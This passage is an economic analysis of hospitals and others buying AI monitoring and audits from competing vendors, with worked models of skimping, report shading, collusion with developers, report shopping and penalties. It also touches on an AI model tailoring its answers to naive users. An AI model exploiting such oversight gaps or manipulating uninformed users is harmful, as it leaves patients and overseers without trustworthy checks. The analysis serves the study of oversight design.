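# Delegating AI oversight to competing vendors when principals are unequally informed

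## Who buys AI oversight, who sells it, and what each can see

AI oversight means testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems on behalf of the people who bear the consequences when those systems go wrong. Some organisations do this themselves, but many lack the staff, technical knowledge or access to the system's inner workings, so they buy oversight from competing outside firms. The economic theory of such arrangements predates AI and grew out of the study of foremen, auditors, car mechanics and doctors. The main problem is that people who need a check often struggle to judge whether it was done properly, and some are much less able to judge than others.

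Suppose a hospital has bought an AI agent to sort patients' messages and book the urgent cases. An agent is a program that carries out several steps without a human approving each one, so the hospital wants an outside firm to watch it. Two firms offer to do this, and both promise a dashboard, a monthly report and an alert if performance drifts. One has clinicians reread a few hundred of the agent's decisions each month, while the other runs a script that catches little besides crashes. Their sample reports look alike, so the hospital cannot tell from them which firm uses which method.

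Although this hospital is invented, real hospitals already buy AI oversight. Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in production and adds a dozen or more a month, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*, and Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 uses of AI running. Both use a platform from Signal 1, a Toronto company. BetaKit's *Signal 1’s AI platform adopted by New York’s Mount Sinai Health System* reports that the company built four hospital AI applications before it turned to selling oversight. Vitea (2026) announced in August that Mercyhealth, a regional system based in Illinois and Wisconsin, had picked its rival platform. In England, Leeds Teaching Hospitals piloted a monitoring service from Newton’s Tree, which the company describes in *Proactive AI monitoring in radiology*. Signal 1 and Vitea both offer an overview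 of every AI tool in use and continuous monitoring of performance, so a buyer could not rank them on those features.

HSCC, an American health-sector security council, warns in its *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) that healthcare organisations often cannot see all the AI components that reach them through subcontractors, offshore developers and open-source code. The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that evaluates more than 23,000 American healthcare organisations and programmes, launched a voluntary AI certification in June 2026. But the certification covers how an organisation deploys and governs AI, not individual products, according to Biz New Orleans' *BENZAIT Powers Nation’s 1st Healthcare AI Certification*.

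### Principals, agents and the vendor between them

Economists call a person who hands over a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. An agent in this sense may be an AI agent or a person, such as a plumber. Problems arise when the two want different things and the principal cannot see everything the agent does or knows. The agent may hide an action, such as putting in little effort, or information it had before the deal, as the seller of a faulty used car does. Agency loss is the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one it gets.

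*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates hidden action with a gold mine whose owner cannot see whether the miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find, rather than a $500 one, from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage the miner slacks, and the owner can expect $1,000. But the owner can see the gold, so a $100 bonus paid only for the large find gets the miner to work hard and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

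*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985), the working paper behind Jean Tirole's 1986 article on collusion in organisations, places a supervisor between principal and agent. The supervisor produces only information about the agent. Examples include a manager, a foreman and a worker, or a firm, an auditor and the company the firm is taking over. In AI oversight, the supervisor is the vendor, an outside organisation or AI service that evaluates, audits or monitors a system for others. The agent is the overseen party, meaning the developer, deployer or firm whose system or conduct the vendor examines.

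The top level can include several parties. A principal is anyone on whose behalf the oversight happens, whether or not they pay for it, so the hospital and its patients are both principals. The buyer chooses and pays the vendor. A relying party is a principal who acts on the vendor's report but neither chose nor paid the vendor, such as a patient, an investor or a regulator.

### Two temptations

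The vendor can skimp by running the script instead of having clinicians reread decisions. Suppose this saves it $40,000 a year. To deter skimping, the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty, whether damages or lost contracts, has to exceed that saving. The penalty therefore has to exceed $800,000 if the chance of discovery is 5%, or $200,000 if it is 20%. If the hospital could never discover the difference, no penalty would deter the vendor.

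The vendor can also do the work and then shade the report to please whoever pays. In Tirole's example, a production engineer samples a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces to the principal, who otherwise sees only that the pieces arrived. If the principal can observe every payment, it can pay the engineer a flat wage, so the engineer gains nothing by lying and reports the true count. But if money or favours can pass unseen between the engineer and the worker, the two can agree on a low count and share the income the worker would have lost for each reported fault. The engineer's reports then become worthless, and the principal would do better not to hire an engineer. Tirole calls this case extreme. Where the principal can observe some outcome that tracks quality, it can tie the supervisor's pay to that outcome and recover part of the information.

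For a report to be honest, honesty must be worth more to the vendor than concealment is worth to the overseen party. Suppose a bad report would cost the developer of the hospital's AI agent $50,000 in lost sales. The developer would then pay up to $50,000 to prevent it. If the vendor gains only $40,000 by reporting truthfully, a side payment of $45,000 leaves both better off and the fault stays out of the report. If honesty is worth $60,000 to the vendor, the developer won't offer enough to outweigh it. That $60,000 could be a bonus for finding faults or the expected loss from being caught concealing them. With a 10% chance of exposure, the vendor would have to stand to lose $600,000 for the expected loss to be that large. When a report affects more sales, the vendor needs a stronger incentive to be honest because the developer would pay more to suppress the report.

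Tirole expected most hidden transfers to take forms other than cash. As evidence, he cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who described foremen at a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly as mostly siding with their workers. Tirole also argued that long relationships make such coalitions easier to sustain, and he thought this partly explained the use of independent consulting firms and the practice of moving civil servants from post to post. A monitoring firm that has worked with the same developer for years has had time to build that kind of relationship.

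The remedies interfere with each other. A flat fee removes the supervisor's reason to lie, but also the reason to work hard. Tirole's main model avoids this problem by taking the supervisor's effort as given. A bonus for each fault rewards effort but encourages the supervisor to report trivial or invented faults. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) combines the temptations to lie and to shirk by letting the overseen party pay the supervisor in advance to stop looking. It finds that the principal can ignore this danger where supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. This offers little reassurance for AI oversight, where a careful test can be expensive and still find nothing.

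### Why a quiet year proves little

Waiting to see which monitor does better may not help the hospital, because oversight can be a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Most purchases are easier to judge. A buyer can inspect a chair beforehand and judge a restaurant after the meal. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the category of credence goods in 1973, with repair services as their typical example, and *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gave the standard account. The expert selling such a service may do too little for the customer's problem (undertreatment), do more than it needs (overtreatment), or bill for work not done (overcharging).

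The chief danger with a monitoring service is undertreatment, and a year without incidents is weak evidence against it. As an invented example, suppose a hospital's AI agent develops a dangerous fault in one year out of ten, a careful monitor catches 90% of such faults and a careless one 30%, and every missed fault leads to visible harm. The hospital then has a 99% chance of getting through a year without harm if its monitor is careful, and a 93% chance if it is careless. If the hospital initially considers both kinds equally likely, one year without harm raises the probability that its monitor is careful from 50% to about 52%, and ten such years raise it to 65%. In practice the hospital would learn more slowly, since some harms from missed faults never come to light. It may even drop the better firm if it treats alerts as bad news, because a careful monitor sends more of them.

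Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk, which proves that the mechanic did replace something. The AI counterpart is to demand the logs of every test. Logs guard against billing for tests that were never run, but a layman cannot tell from them whether the tests were the right ones. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the market can keep experts honest if customers have the same needs and value a solution equally, customer and expert are in effect committed to treatment once the diagnosis is made, and either the customer can verify what the expert provided or the expert is liable for providing too little. But a rural clinic and a teaching hospital differ in their needs and in what a solution is worth to them, and liability is hard to enforce in court when a missed fault harmed nobody. The model also leaves out the effort in diagnosis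 that customers cannot observe, an important omission when diagnosis is all the vendor sells.

### Informed and uninformed principals

Only an informed principal can tell careful oversight from careless oversight before relying on it. Mount Sinai has an assurance lab, a team that tests higher-risk AI tools for performance and bias before deployment, so it is much better informed than a clinic with one IT manager.

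Uninformed buyers may be naive and take a report at face value, or wary and discount it because they know it may be poor. Suppose careful monitoring is worth 100 to a hospital, careless monitoring is worth 20, and careful work costs the vendor 70. A naive hospital will pay up to 100 for either kind. A wary hospital that thinks half the vendors are careless will pay at most 60, which doesn't cover the cost of careful work, so careful vendors stop bidding for its business. Once the hospital realizes this, it will pay no more than 20, which keeps it from overpaying but still leaves it with careless monitoring.

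Field experiments confirm that experts treat customers according to how much the customers seem to know. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe a study in Athens in which research assistants took 348 taxi rides posing as locals, as Greeks from elsewhere or as foreigners. Passengers who said they did not know the city got detours about twice as long as the locals did. Seeming not to know the tariff raised the rate of overcharging from 6% to 22%. Life insurance agents in India gave better advice to customers who appeared sophisticated. *Heterogeneity in Expertise in a Credence Goods Setting*, a study of the American operations of the Big Four audit firms, found a similar pattern when the client is a company. Specialist partners charge more even for simple audits, and this premium shrinks when the client knows more relative to the auditor. Unlike the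 taxi experiment, which controlled what drivers heard, the audit study shows only an association.

Partial knowledge does not always help customers. In a German experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also review, secret shoppers took a computer for repair. Those who offered a correct guess about the fault faced the same prices as those who offered no guess, and those who guessed wrong faced prices twice as high. In a laboratory study by Schneider and colleagues, customers received imperfect information about their own problem. Experts and customers at low risk of a serious problem gained at the expense of high-risk customers, whom the experts cheated more often.

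A principal may also have the expertise to oversee AI but lack the time, which is a different problem from lacking information. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the term "span of control" from management research for the number of workers, or AI agents, that one person can reliably supervise. At Mount Sinai, checking one tool may mean mapping workflows, designing and running tests and setting up monitoring, and the hospital's digital chief, Robbie Freeman, told TechTarget that it cannot yet automate the whole process. An expert who examines one report in twenty, chosen at random, still has a 5% chance of catching a careless vendor on each report, while a layman who reads all twenty has no chance. More disclosure may help a principal who lacks facts, but it only gives one who lacks time more to read.

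### Who does the buying

In one form of the market, the principal buys the oversight, as the hospital does. Informed and uninformed principals may then sort, meaning that they end up with different vendors. The teaching hospital, for example, gets the vendor that uses clinicians, and the clinic gets the one that uses a script. Even without sorting, a vendor that can tailor its service may do worse work for clients who check less closely, as the Athens drivers did. If a vendor has to give every client the same service, its informed clients may keep it careful for the others too, provided there are enough informed clients to justify the cost of careful work.

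The quality gap measures the damage. It is the difference between informed and uninformed principals in the quality of oversight they receive, net of price. If the teaching hospital pays 75 for monitoring worth 100, it comes out 25 ahead. If a clinic pays 15 for monitoring worth 20, it comes out 5 ahead, and the gap is 20. If the clinic instead pays 75 for the same monitoring, it loses 55, and the gap is 80.

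In the other form, the overseen party is the buyer. A developer hires an evaluator and shows the report to customers, regulators or the public, a common arrangement for the most capable AI models. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) distinguish auditors whom the AI developer selects or pays from those independent of it, such as public bodies. They cite accounting research in which private auditors fall short when they share conflicts of interest with the firms they audit. In Tirole's model, the supervisor and the agent need a hidden channel for their bargain. Here, the developer can legally reward a favorable report through the fee and the prospect of next year's contract.

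The developer chooses a vendor according to how closely relying parties will examine the report. Informed parties won't be persuaded by a careless report, which gives the developer reason to pay for a careful one, but naive parties will accept the cheapest favourable report. The developer may also shop for a report by obtaining several assessments, or sounding out several vendors, and using only the most favourable. Wary relying parties will discount any report, so a developer with a sound system struggles to get credit for it. One possible remedy is a back-check, a second, independent examination of a sample of the vendor's work. It makes it more likely that poor work will be discovered, even if no relying party can judge a report.

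The guidance behind the Joint Commission's certification lets hospitals get AI monitoring from third-party vendors or as part of the AI supplier's own support, according to *Part 5 of the “Preparing for Joint Commission AI Certification” series*, a blog guide for hospitals. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) suggest that policymakers consider requiring suppliers of healthcare AI to put monitoring in place themselves. This would spare clinics a choice they are badly equipped to make, but the supplier would then choose who monitors its own product.

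One organisation can be both a buyer of oversight and the party overseen. The first American health system to earn the certification is a client of BENZAIT, a New Orleans consultancy that assesses the risks of its AI tools and helps run its AI programme. The health system is the buyer and a principal in that contract, but it was the overseen party in the certification review. According to Biz New Orleans, BENZAIT assembled the evidence for each standard in that review.

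## A worked model: when informed buyers protect uninformed ones

The number of informed clients needed to keep a vendor careful depends on how much care costs and how much the vendor can charge. The figures in the example below are illustrative.

Suppose an AI agent causes a loss of 100 with probability 0.1, so a client without review expects to lose 10. Careful review costs the vendor 4 and catches 90% of faults in time, so it is worth 9 to the client. Careless review costs the vendor 1 and catches 30%, so it is worth 3. Vendors charge 7 for either.

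| | Careful review | Careless review |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the client | 9 | 3 |
| Cost to the vendor | 4 | 1 |
| Surplus (worth minus cost) | 5 | 2 |
| Client's gain at a price of 7 | 2 | −4 |
| Vendor's profit at a price of 7 | 3 | 6 |

Careful review creates more total value for the buyer and vendor, but the vendor earns twice as much by being careless. Informed buyers recognise a careless vendor and leave it for a careful one, while uninformed buyers pick a vendor at random and stay.

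### One standard of service for every client

Let λ (lambda) stand for the share of buyers who are informed, and p for the price. A careful vendor earns p − 4 on each client. A careless one earns p − 1, but only on its uninformed clients, because the others leave. A vendor that treats all clients alike therefore stays careful if

p − 4 ≥ (1 − λ)(p − 1),

which works out to λ ≥ 3/(p − 1). The 3 is what the vendor saves by skimping on a client, and p − 1 is what it loses when a client walks out.

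At a price of 7, at least half the buyers must be informed for vendors to stay careful. A careful vendor with 100 clients earns 300. If it turns careless and the 50 informed clients leave, it earns 6 on each of the remaining 50, which is also 300, so it gains nothing. The 50 uninformed clients therefore get careful review even though they can't recognise it. Buyers who compare offers improve the offers everyone else gets, an effect economists call a search externality. *Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2015) surveys models in which this effect arises and models in which it disappears or reverses.

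At a price of 5, the careful vendor earns only 1 per client and the careless one earns 4, so vendors stay careful only if at least 75% of buyers are informed. Price competition can weaken the protection, because a vendor with thin margins loses less when a client leaves. The same condition gives the lowest price at which vendors stay careful, 1 + 3/λ. This is 7 when half the buyers are informed and 9 when 37.5% are. A review is worth 9 to buyers, so if fewer than 37.5% are informed, no price they would accept keeps every vendor careful.

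Uninformed buyers may respond to a price cut naively or warily. Suppose half the buyers are informed, every vendor charges 7, and one cuts its price to 5. Naive buyers see a bargain, switch to that vendor, and pay 5 for a review worth 3. Wary buyers realize that careful review is no longer profitable at that price and treat the cut as a warning. This protects them, but it also makes price cuts a poor way to win customers. In one of Armstrong's models, two sellers offer a basic product with an extra, and only informed buyers see the price of the extra before they commit. Wary buyers infer from an unusually low basic price that the extra will be expensive. In his numerical example, the total price, adjusted for the benefit of the extra, is 0.625 when no buyers are informed, 0.71 when half are, and 0.50 when all are. The first few informed buyers make everyone worse off. When the uninformed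 buyers are naive, by contrast, every increase in the informed share helps.

If fewer than half of buyers are informed, some vendors turn careless while others stay careful. As more vendors turn careless, each remaining careful vendor gets more of the informed buyers, until careful and careless vendors earn the same. With 12 vendors and 240 buyers, 60 of them informed, each vendor gets 15 of the 180 uninformed buyers. If eight vendors are careless, each earns 15 × 6 = 90. The four careful vendors also share the 60 informed buyers, so each has 30 buyers and earns 30 × 3 = 90.

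| Informed share of buyers | Careless share of vendors | Informed buyer's gain | Uninformed buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 2 | 2 |
| 40% | 33% | 2 | 0 |
| 25% | 67% | 2 | −2 |
| 10% | 89% | 2 | −3.3 |

*Informed and uninformed buyers at a price of 7, with uniform service.*

*Bargains and Ripoffs* (Salop and Stiglitz, 1977) describes a similar market, except that its stores sell the same good at different prices. Informed buyers always go to a cheap store, so the expensive stores sell only to uninformed buyers, who shop at random. In *A Model of Sales* (1980), Varian objected that buyers would eventually learn which stores were expensive. In his model, each store keeps changing its price, so buyers can't use past experience to tell which store is cheap today. His objection has less force in AI oversight, where ten years without an incident would barely help buyers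 distinguish a careful monitor from a careless one.

Varian's stores face a choice like the monitoring vendor's. A low price wins all the informed buyers if no rival goes lower, while a high price earns more from the uninformed buyers who come in. His example has two stores, twice as many uninformed buyers as informed ones, and a maximum price of 1. Uninformed buyers pay 0.69 on average. He gives 0.31 for informed buyers, which cannot be right because neither store charges less than 0.50. His formula counts only the cases where one particular store is cheapest and omits those where the other is. Including both gives 0.61.

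The slip affects Varian's conclusion that additional uninformed buyers raise the price the uninformed pay but lower it for the informed, because they attract more stores. With the correction, in an example where the uninformed become three times as numerous as the informed and a third store opens, the average price rises for both groups, to 0.79 for the uninformed and 0.64 for the informed.

Adding sellers does not solve the problem either. Armstrong shows that, when the share of informed buyers is held constant, more sellers lower the price informed buyers pay and raise the price uninformed buyers pay. Each seller becomes less likely to be the cheapest, so it concentrates on buyers who don't compare prices. In the worked example, where all vendors charge 7, the number of vendors does not affect the condition on λ.

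Wary buyers would not accept the average loss of 2 in the table's third row. Suppose some vendors openly sell careless review at its cost of 1, which leaves the client a gain of 2. If all 180 uninformed buyers are wary, 120 will switch to this cheaper review. The other 60 will stay in the market at a price of 7, where the 60 informed buyers now make up half the customers, enough to keep those vendors careful. Every buyer gains 2, so the quality gap is zero. Yet half of all buyers have monitoring that misses 70% of dangerous faults, and each forgoes a surplus of 3 that careful review would have created.

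These results assume that a vendor cannot vary its service from client to client, and that informed buyers notice carelessness quickly and can switch vendors without expense or delay. If a hospital takes a year to replace a monitoring platform built into its record system, the careless vendor keeps earning 6 on that client during that year. The informed share then has to be higher than 3/(p − 1).

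### Service tailored to the client

Once a vendor can recognise naive clients, who never look closely, it can decide how careful to be with each client separately. It earns 3 on an informed client by being careful and would lose that client otherwise. On a naive client it earns 6 by being careless. The share λ no longer affects the vendor's choice, so a naive client gets a careless review even if 99 clients in 100 are informed. The naive client pays 7 for a review worth 3 and loses 4, while an informed client gains 2, which makes the quality gap 6.

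The gap could grow if vendors also charged informed and naive buyers different prices. Armstrong notes that when Varian's sellers can do this, competition brings the informed buyers' price down to cost, while the others pay the monopoly price. In the worked example, informed buyers would pay 4 for careful review and gain 5. A naive buyer who believes the review is careful and does not compare prices would pay up to 9 and lose up to 6.

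A wary buyer will pay at most 3, so it chooses cheap review, like the wary hospital in the earlier example. This creates a surplus of 2, whereas careful review would create 5. In their 2012 work on financial advice, Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani also distinguish naive clients from wary ones.

A monitoring company can learn which clients look closely by tracking who opens its reports and who asks how it drew a sample. Johnen (2015), in *Dynamic Competition in Deceptive Markets*, studies firms that use records of past behaviour to tell naive customers from sophisticated ones and then make each group a different offer. In competitive markets, such data are highly valuable to a firm only if they identify the naive customers. An AI model that adapts to each user could tailor its answers in much the same way.

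Vendors may not need to tell sophisticated customers from naive ones. In another of Armstrong's models, each seller offers a choice of two contracts: one with a higher basic price and the extra sold at cost, and one with a low basic price and an expensive extra. Sophisticated customers add up the likely total and choose the first, while naive customers expect never to need the extra and choose the second. A car dealer might sell one car with servicing included and a cheaper one with expensive servicing later. A monitoring company could do the same with a cheap dashboard and a high hourly fee for investigating whatever it shows.

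An expert can profit from withholding good service even when it costs nothing to provide. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov (2014), in *Too Much or Too Little?*, model an expert with market power who can diagnose each customer's needs for free. The expert offers full advice and the whole range of products to part of the market, and a limited range without advice to the rest. Customers without advice get too little quality if customers differ mainly in how much they value a solution, and too much if customers differ mainly in how likely they are to need the expensive product. The paper's examples come from the computer industry. In the 1980s, IBM sold large and small systems through trained staff, while discount stores sold its low-powered machines. All buyers in the model are rational, so educating them about vendors' tricks would not end the practice.

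*Consumer Information in a Market for Expert Services* (Hyndman and Ozerturk, 2008) questions whether experts single out uninformed customers. It models a monopolist expert who has to fix the problem but can charge for an expensive repair after doing a cheap one. Some customers know how much the expensive repair would be worth to them, and the expert can tell who they are. The model has no equilibrium in which the expert cheats only the uninformed. The expert most often cheats informed customers who value the expensive repair highly.

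Informed customers in Hyndman and Ozerturk's model know their own stakes but cannot tell which repair they received, whereas the informed buyers in the worked example can judge the work. A hospital that has calculated what an AI failure would cost but cannot evaluate a monitoring report is informed only in the first sense, and its knowledge may make it a better target for overcharging. The expert in their model also always solves the problem, so the danger is an inflated bill rather than undertreatment.

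Tailored service can also reverse the externality, so that uninformed buyers subsidise informed ones. Suppose vendors cannot tell clients apart when they sign the contract and must quote everyone the same price, but later learn which clients are informed. They serve informed clients carefully and the others carelessly, so the average cost per client is 4λ + (1 − λ), or 1 + 3λ. Competition pushes the price down to this level. With 25% informed buyers, the price is 1.75, so an informed buyer gains 7.25 and an uninformed one gains 1.25. If the informed share rises to 50%, the price rises to 2.50 and the gains fall to 6.50 and 0.50. The quality gap is 6 in both cases.

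Armstrong calls this a ripoff externality and gives British bank accounts as an example. In 2006, fees for unauthorised overdrafts made up about 30% of the banks' revenue from current accounts. Roughly three quarters of account holders paid none of these fees, while 1.4 million customers each paid more than £500. The fees helped fund free banking for everyone else. Informed clients of a monitoring service could likewise benefit financially when their vendor neglects other clients, which would make them unreliable allies for anyone who wants to reform the market.

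### When attention costs something

So far, buyers have been either informed or uninformed, but an uninformed buyer can often become informed at a cost, for instance by hiring a specialist for a week or planting known faults to see whether the vendor finds them. Let k be the cost of learning which vendors are careful. Varian likewise lets buyers learn every store's price for a fixed cost, which he compares to the effort of reading newspaper advertisements.

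If every vendor were careful, no buyer would spend k on checking. But if nobody checked, each vendor would gain by becoming careless. A market that settles between these extremes must therefore have some share x of careless vendors. A buyer who does not check has a chance x of receiving a review worth 3 instead of 9, so checking is worth 6x on average. Buyers are indifferent between checking and not checking when 6x = k, or x = k/6. If checking costs 1.5, a quarter of vendors are careless.

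The informed share must also make vendors indifferent between careful and careless review. For example, a market might have four vendors, one of them careless, and 28 buyers, 12 of whom check. The 16 who don't check spread evenly, four to a vendor. The careless vendor earns 6 per client, or 4 × 6 = 24. Each careful vendor also gets four informed buyers, so it has eight clients and earns 3 from each, or 8 × 3 = 24. The informed share is 12/28, or 3/7. Both kinds of buyer end up with 0.5 on average. Those who check gain 2 from careful review and spend 1.5 on checking, while those who don't check have a 3/4 chance of gaining 2 and a 1/4 chance of losing 4.

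If all vendors had been careful without anyone checking, each buyer would have gained 2. Compared with that, the 28 buyers together are 42 worse off. Of this 42, vendors collect 12 as extra profit, buyers spend 18 on checking, and 12 is lost because four buyers received careless review. Buyers would do better if they could agree to check more, since each check also pushes vendors to serve other buyers well. But no single buyer has a reason to pay for that benefit to others. Armstrong finds the same free-riding with prices, where too few buyers choose to become informed.

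The market can also get stuck in a worse state. If every vendor is careless, checking is pointless because there is no careful vendor to switch to, and a vendor that became careful would bear the extra cost without anyone noticing. In this state, naive buyers each lose 4 at a price of 7, and wary buyers accept only cheap review. Making checks cheaper would not change this unless careful vendors appeared at the same time.

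Letting buyers choose whether to check also changes the effect of price competition. At a price of 5, with k still at 1.5, the careless share remains a quarter because the benefit of checking doesn't depend on the price. More buyers have to check, 69% instead of 43%, but their average gain still rises from 0.5 to 2.5. Lower prices therefore erode quality when the informed share is fixed, as with clinics that cannot become informed, but when buyers can respond, more of them have to check instead.

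The cost of checking varies between buyers. Suppose it is 0.6 for a large hospital with its own testing team and 5 for a small clinic. If 60% of buyers are large hospitals, not all of them need to check. They stop once the careless share falls to 10%, where checking is worth exactly 0.6. Clinics never check, but they then gain 1.4 on average, the same as hospitals, so they benefit from the hospitals' expertise without paying for it.

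If only 40% of buyers are large hospitals, all the hospitals check and still gain 1.4 after paying for the check. But a third of vendors are now careless, and the clinics gain nothing on average. If the hospitals' share falls to 25%, two thirds of vendors are careless. Naive clinics then lose 2 on average, and wary ones switch to cheap review. The hospitals still gain 1.4, so they would have no reason to complain.

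The effect of lowering the cost of checking also depends on whose cost falls. Halving the hospitals' cost to 0.3 would help clinics in the market where hospitals are 60% of buyers, because more hospitals would check and the careless share would fall to 5%. It would not help clinics in the market where hospitals are 40% of buyers, because every hospital there already checks. Lowering the clinics' cost from 5 to 1.5 would help in that market, because about one clinic in twenty would start to check and the careless share would fall from a third to a quarter. All clinics would gain 0.5 on average.

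The hospitals escape harm only because they pay once for a list of all the careful vendors. If they have to examine vendors one at a time, at a cost of 0.5 each, the clinics' inattention harms them too. When all vendors are careful, a hospital needs only one examination. When two thirds are careless, it needs three on average and spends 1.5, which leaves 0.5 of its gain of 2. Gamp and Krähmer (2022), in *Competition in search markets with naive consumers*, find this kind of harm in a market where firms can design inferior products and promote them to buyers who misjudge them. Good and bad products coexist, so sophisticated buyers have to search longer for the good ones.

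In Gamp and Krähmer's model, the share of good products falls towards zero as searching becomes easier. This is the reverse of the worked example, where a lower k means fewer careless vendors. The results differ because a buyer who pays k learns which vendors are careful, whereas naive buyers in their model can look at a product and still misjudge it. Standardising product information makes searching easier and may therefore do harm, which Gamp and Krähmer contrast with educating naive buyers.

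Armstrong describes a model that supports the opposite policy. Two sellers of an identical product can confuse buyers by presenting their prices in different formats, and requiring a common format drives prices down to cost. The conclusions differ because buyers in his model know the quality of what they are comparing, and only the price is obscure. With AI oversight the quality is hidden, so a standard report template might help a clinic compare fees without helping it tell which report is based on careful work. A template would help more if it required facts that an outsider could verify, such as the number of decisions a clinician had reread.

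Customers can also check an expert's advice by getting a second opinion. Hyndman and Ozerturk credit Asher Wolinsky's 1993 model with showing that, when many experts compete, customers' search for second opinions and experts' concern for their reputation can eliminate cheating. They also cite later work by Wolinsky and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, which is closer to AI oversight because second opinions there give experts a reason to put effort into the diagnosis itself.

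In the worked example, however, a full second review would cost at least 4, as much as doing the original work carefully. Checking is worth 6x, so a buyer would pay this only if at least two thirds of vendors were careless, and wary buyers would have left before then. A second opinion can discipline vendors only if it costs much less than the original work, as a back-check on a small sample could.

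Buyers can even check too much when vendors differ in how well they suit a client rather than in how careful they are. In Armstrong's example, each of two sellers has an even chance of suiting a given buyer. Buyers who cannot tell which product suits them treat the two as interchangeable, which forces prices down. Informed buyers often want only one of the products, so its seller can charge them more. If finding out costs as little as 0.1, every buyer does so and ends up worse off than if nobody had. Something similar could happen if one monitoring firm specialised in radiology and another in patient messages. The argument for informing more buyers is strongest when the information is about how careful the vendors are.

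### Adding a penalty

A penalty can take over some of the work of informed buyers. Let f be the expected penalty, after allowing for the chance of discovery, for each client that a vendor serves carelessly. A careless vendor now earns p − 1 − f on each client that stays. With uniform service, the condition for careful work becomes

p − 4 ≥ (1 − λ)(p − 1 − f).

At a price of 7 and with 25% informed buyers, a penalty of 2 is enough. The careless vendor's margin falls from 6 to 4, and because it keeps only three quarters of its clients, it earns an average of 3 per original client, the same as if it had been careful. If 40% of buyers are informed, a penalty of 1 is enough.

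With tailored service, the vendor can skimp on inattentive clients without losing the others, so the penalty has to cancel the whole saving of 3 on each inattentive client. The penalty needed doesn't depend on the price or the share of informed clients. If an inspector discovers careless work 5% of the time, the fine would have to be 40 per client with uniform service and 60 with tailored service, compared with a fee of 7. A regulator that believes service is uniform when vendors are tailoring it will set the penalty a third too low, and only the inattentive clients will be harmed.

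A fine also requires someone who can show afterwards that the work was careless. Verifiability is very important in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory, but laboratory evidence gives less reason to rely on it. Dulleck and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which verifiability played at best a minor role, and later work that attributed this to experts caring about how gains are divided between themselves and their customers. A company that sells monitoring to thousands of clients may behave more like the theory's profit-maximising vendor than a student in a laboratory does.

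Another weakness of the penalty of 2 is that it relies on a quarter of buyers staying informed whatever happens. If those buyers have to pay to check, they will stop once all vendors are careful, and some vendors will then become careless again. With k at 1.5, a quarter of vendors end up careless, the same share as without the penalty, because that is the share at which checking is just worth its cost. But the share of buyers who check is lower with the penalty, at 20% instead of 43%, so the proportion who receive careless review rises from one in seven to one in five.

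Armstrong gives a similar example with a price cap. Two sellers offer a product worth 1 to each buyer, and comparing their prices costs 0.05. About 95% of buyers compare, and the average buyer spends about 0.1 in total, though an unlucky few pay close to 1. A regulator then caps the price at 0.25 to protect those few. Comparing is no longer worthwhile, so everyone stops, both sellers charge the maximum, and the average buyer's spending rises to 0.25. Armstrong suggests this as one possible explanation for evidence that, for much of the period from 1979 to 1989, average credit card rates in the United States were higher in states that capped them. The researchers who collected the evidence argued instead that the caps gave lenders a common rate to settle on.

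A penalty of at least 3 avoids the problem in the worked example, because careful work is then at least as profitable as skimping, even with a client who never checks.

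## Theorems on competition among misaligned AI providers

In the worked model, competition protected uninformed buyers only when enough informed buyers could spot careless work and leave. Recent theorems on AI markets give more reason for optimism. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that competition can give a single user advice as good as a perfectly loyal adviser's, even if every adviser in the market is biased. The theorems concern AI advice in general, which would include a service that tells a hospital whether to trust its message-sorting agent.

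Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model responds to anything the user may write. A provider can do this by releasing a model with fixed weights. The user learns the rules, decides how to converse with the models, and then acts. Providers care which action she takes, whether or not she used their model. They charge no fee, and a good rule costs them no more than a bad one, so the risk is that they will slant their advice rather than skimp on its quality.

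### Biases that cancel out

Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the values that the k providers place on the same outcome. The market alignment condition requires non-negative weights w₁ to wₖ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state of the facts

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Some mixture of the providers' utility functions, plus a constant, must come within ε of the user's, but no single provider has to want what the user wants. Adding a constant changes nobody's preferences because it shifts the utility of every outcome by the same amount.

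Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI models whose sponsors are drug companies. Each model favours good treatment but also favours its sponsor's drugs. Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and the right drug is worth 10 to the doctor and the wrong one 4. Each maker shares these values but gains an extra 8 whenever the doctor prescribes its own drug. (The figures are invented.)

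| | Doctor | Maker A | Maker B | Makers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient needs A, gets A | 10 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Patient needs A, gets B | 4 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Patient needs B, gets A | 4 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Patient needs B, gets B | 10 | 10 | 18 | 14 |

Each maker wants its own drug prescribed to every patient, but the average of the makers' values is exactly 4 above the doctor's value in every row. The condition therefore holds with equal weights, c = −4 and ε = 0.

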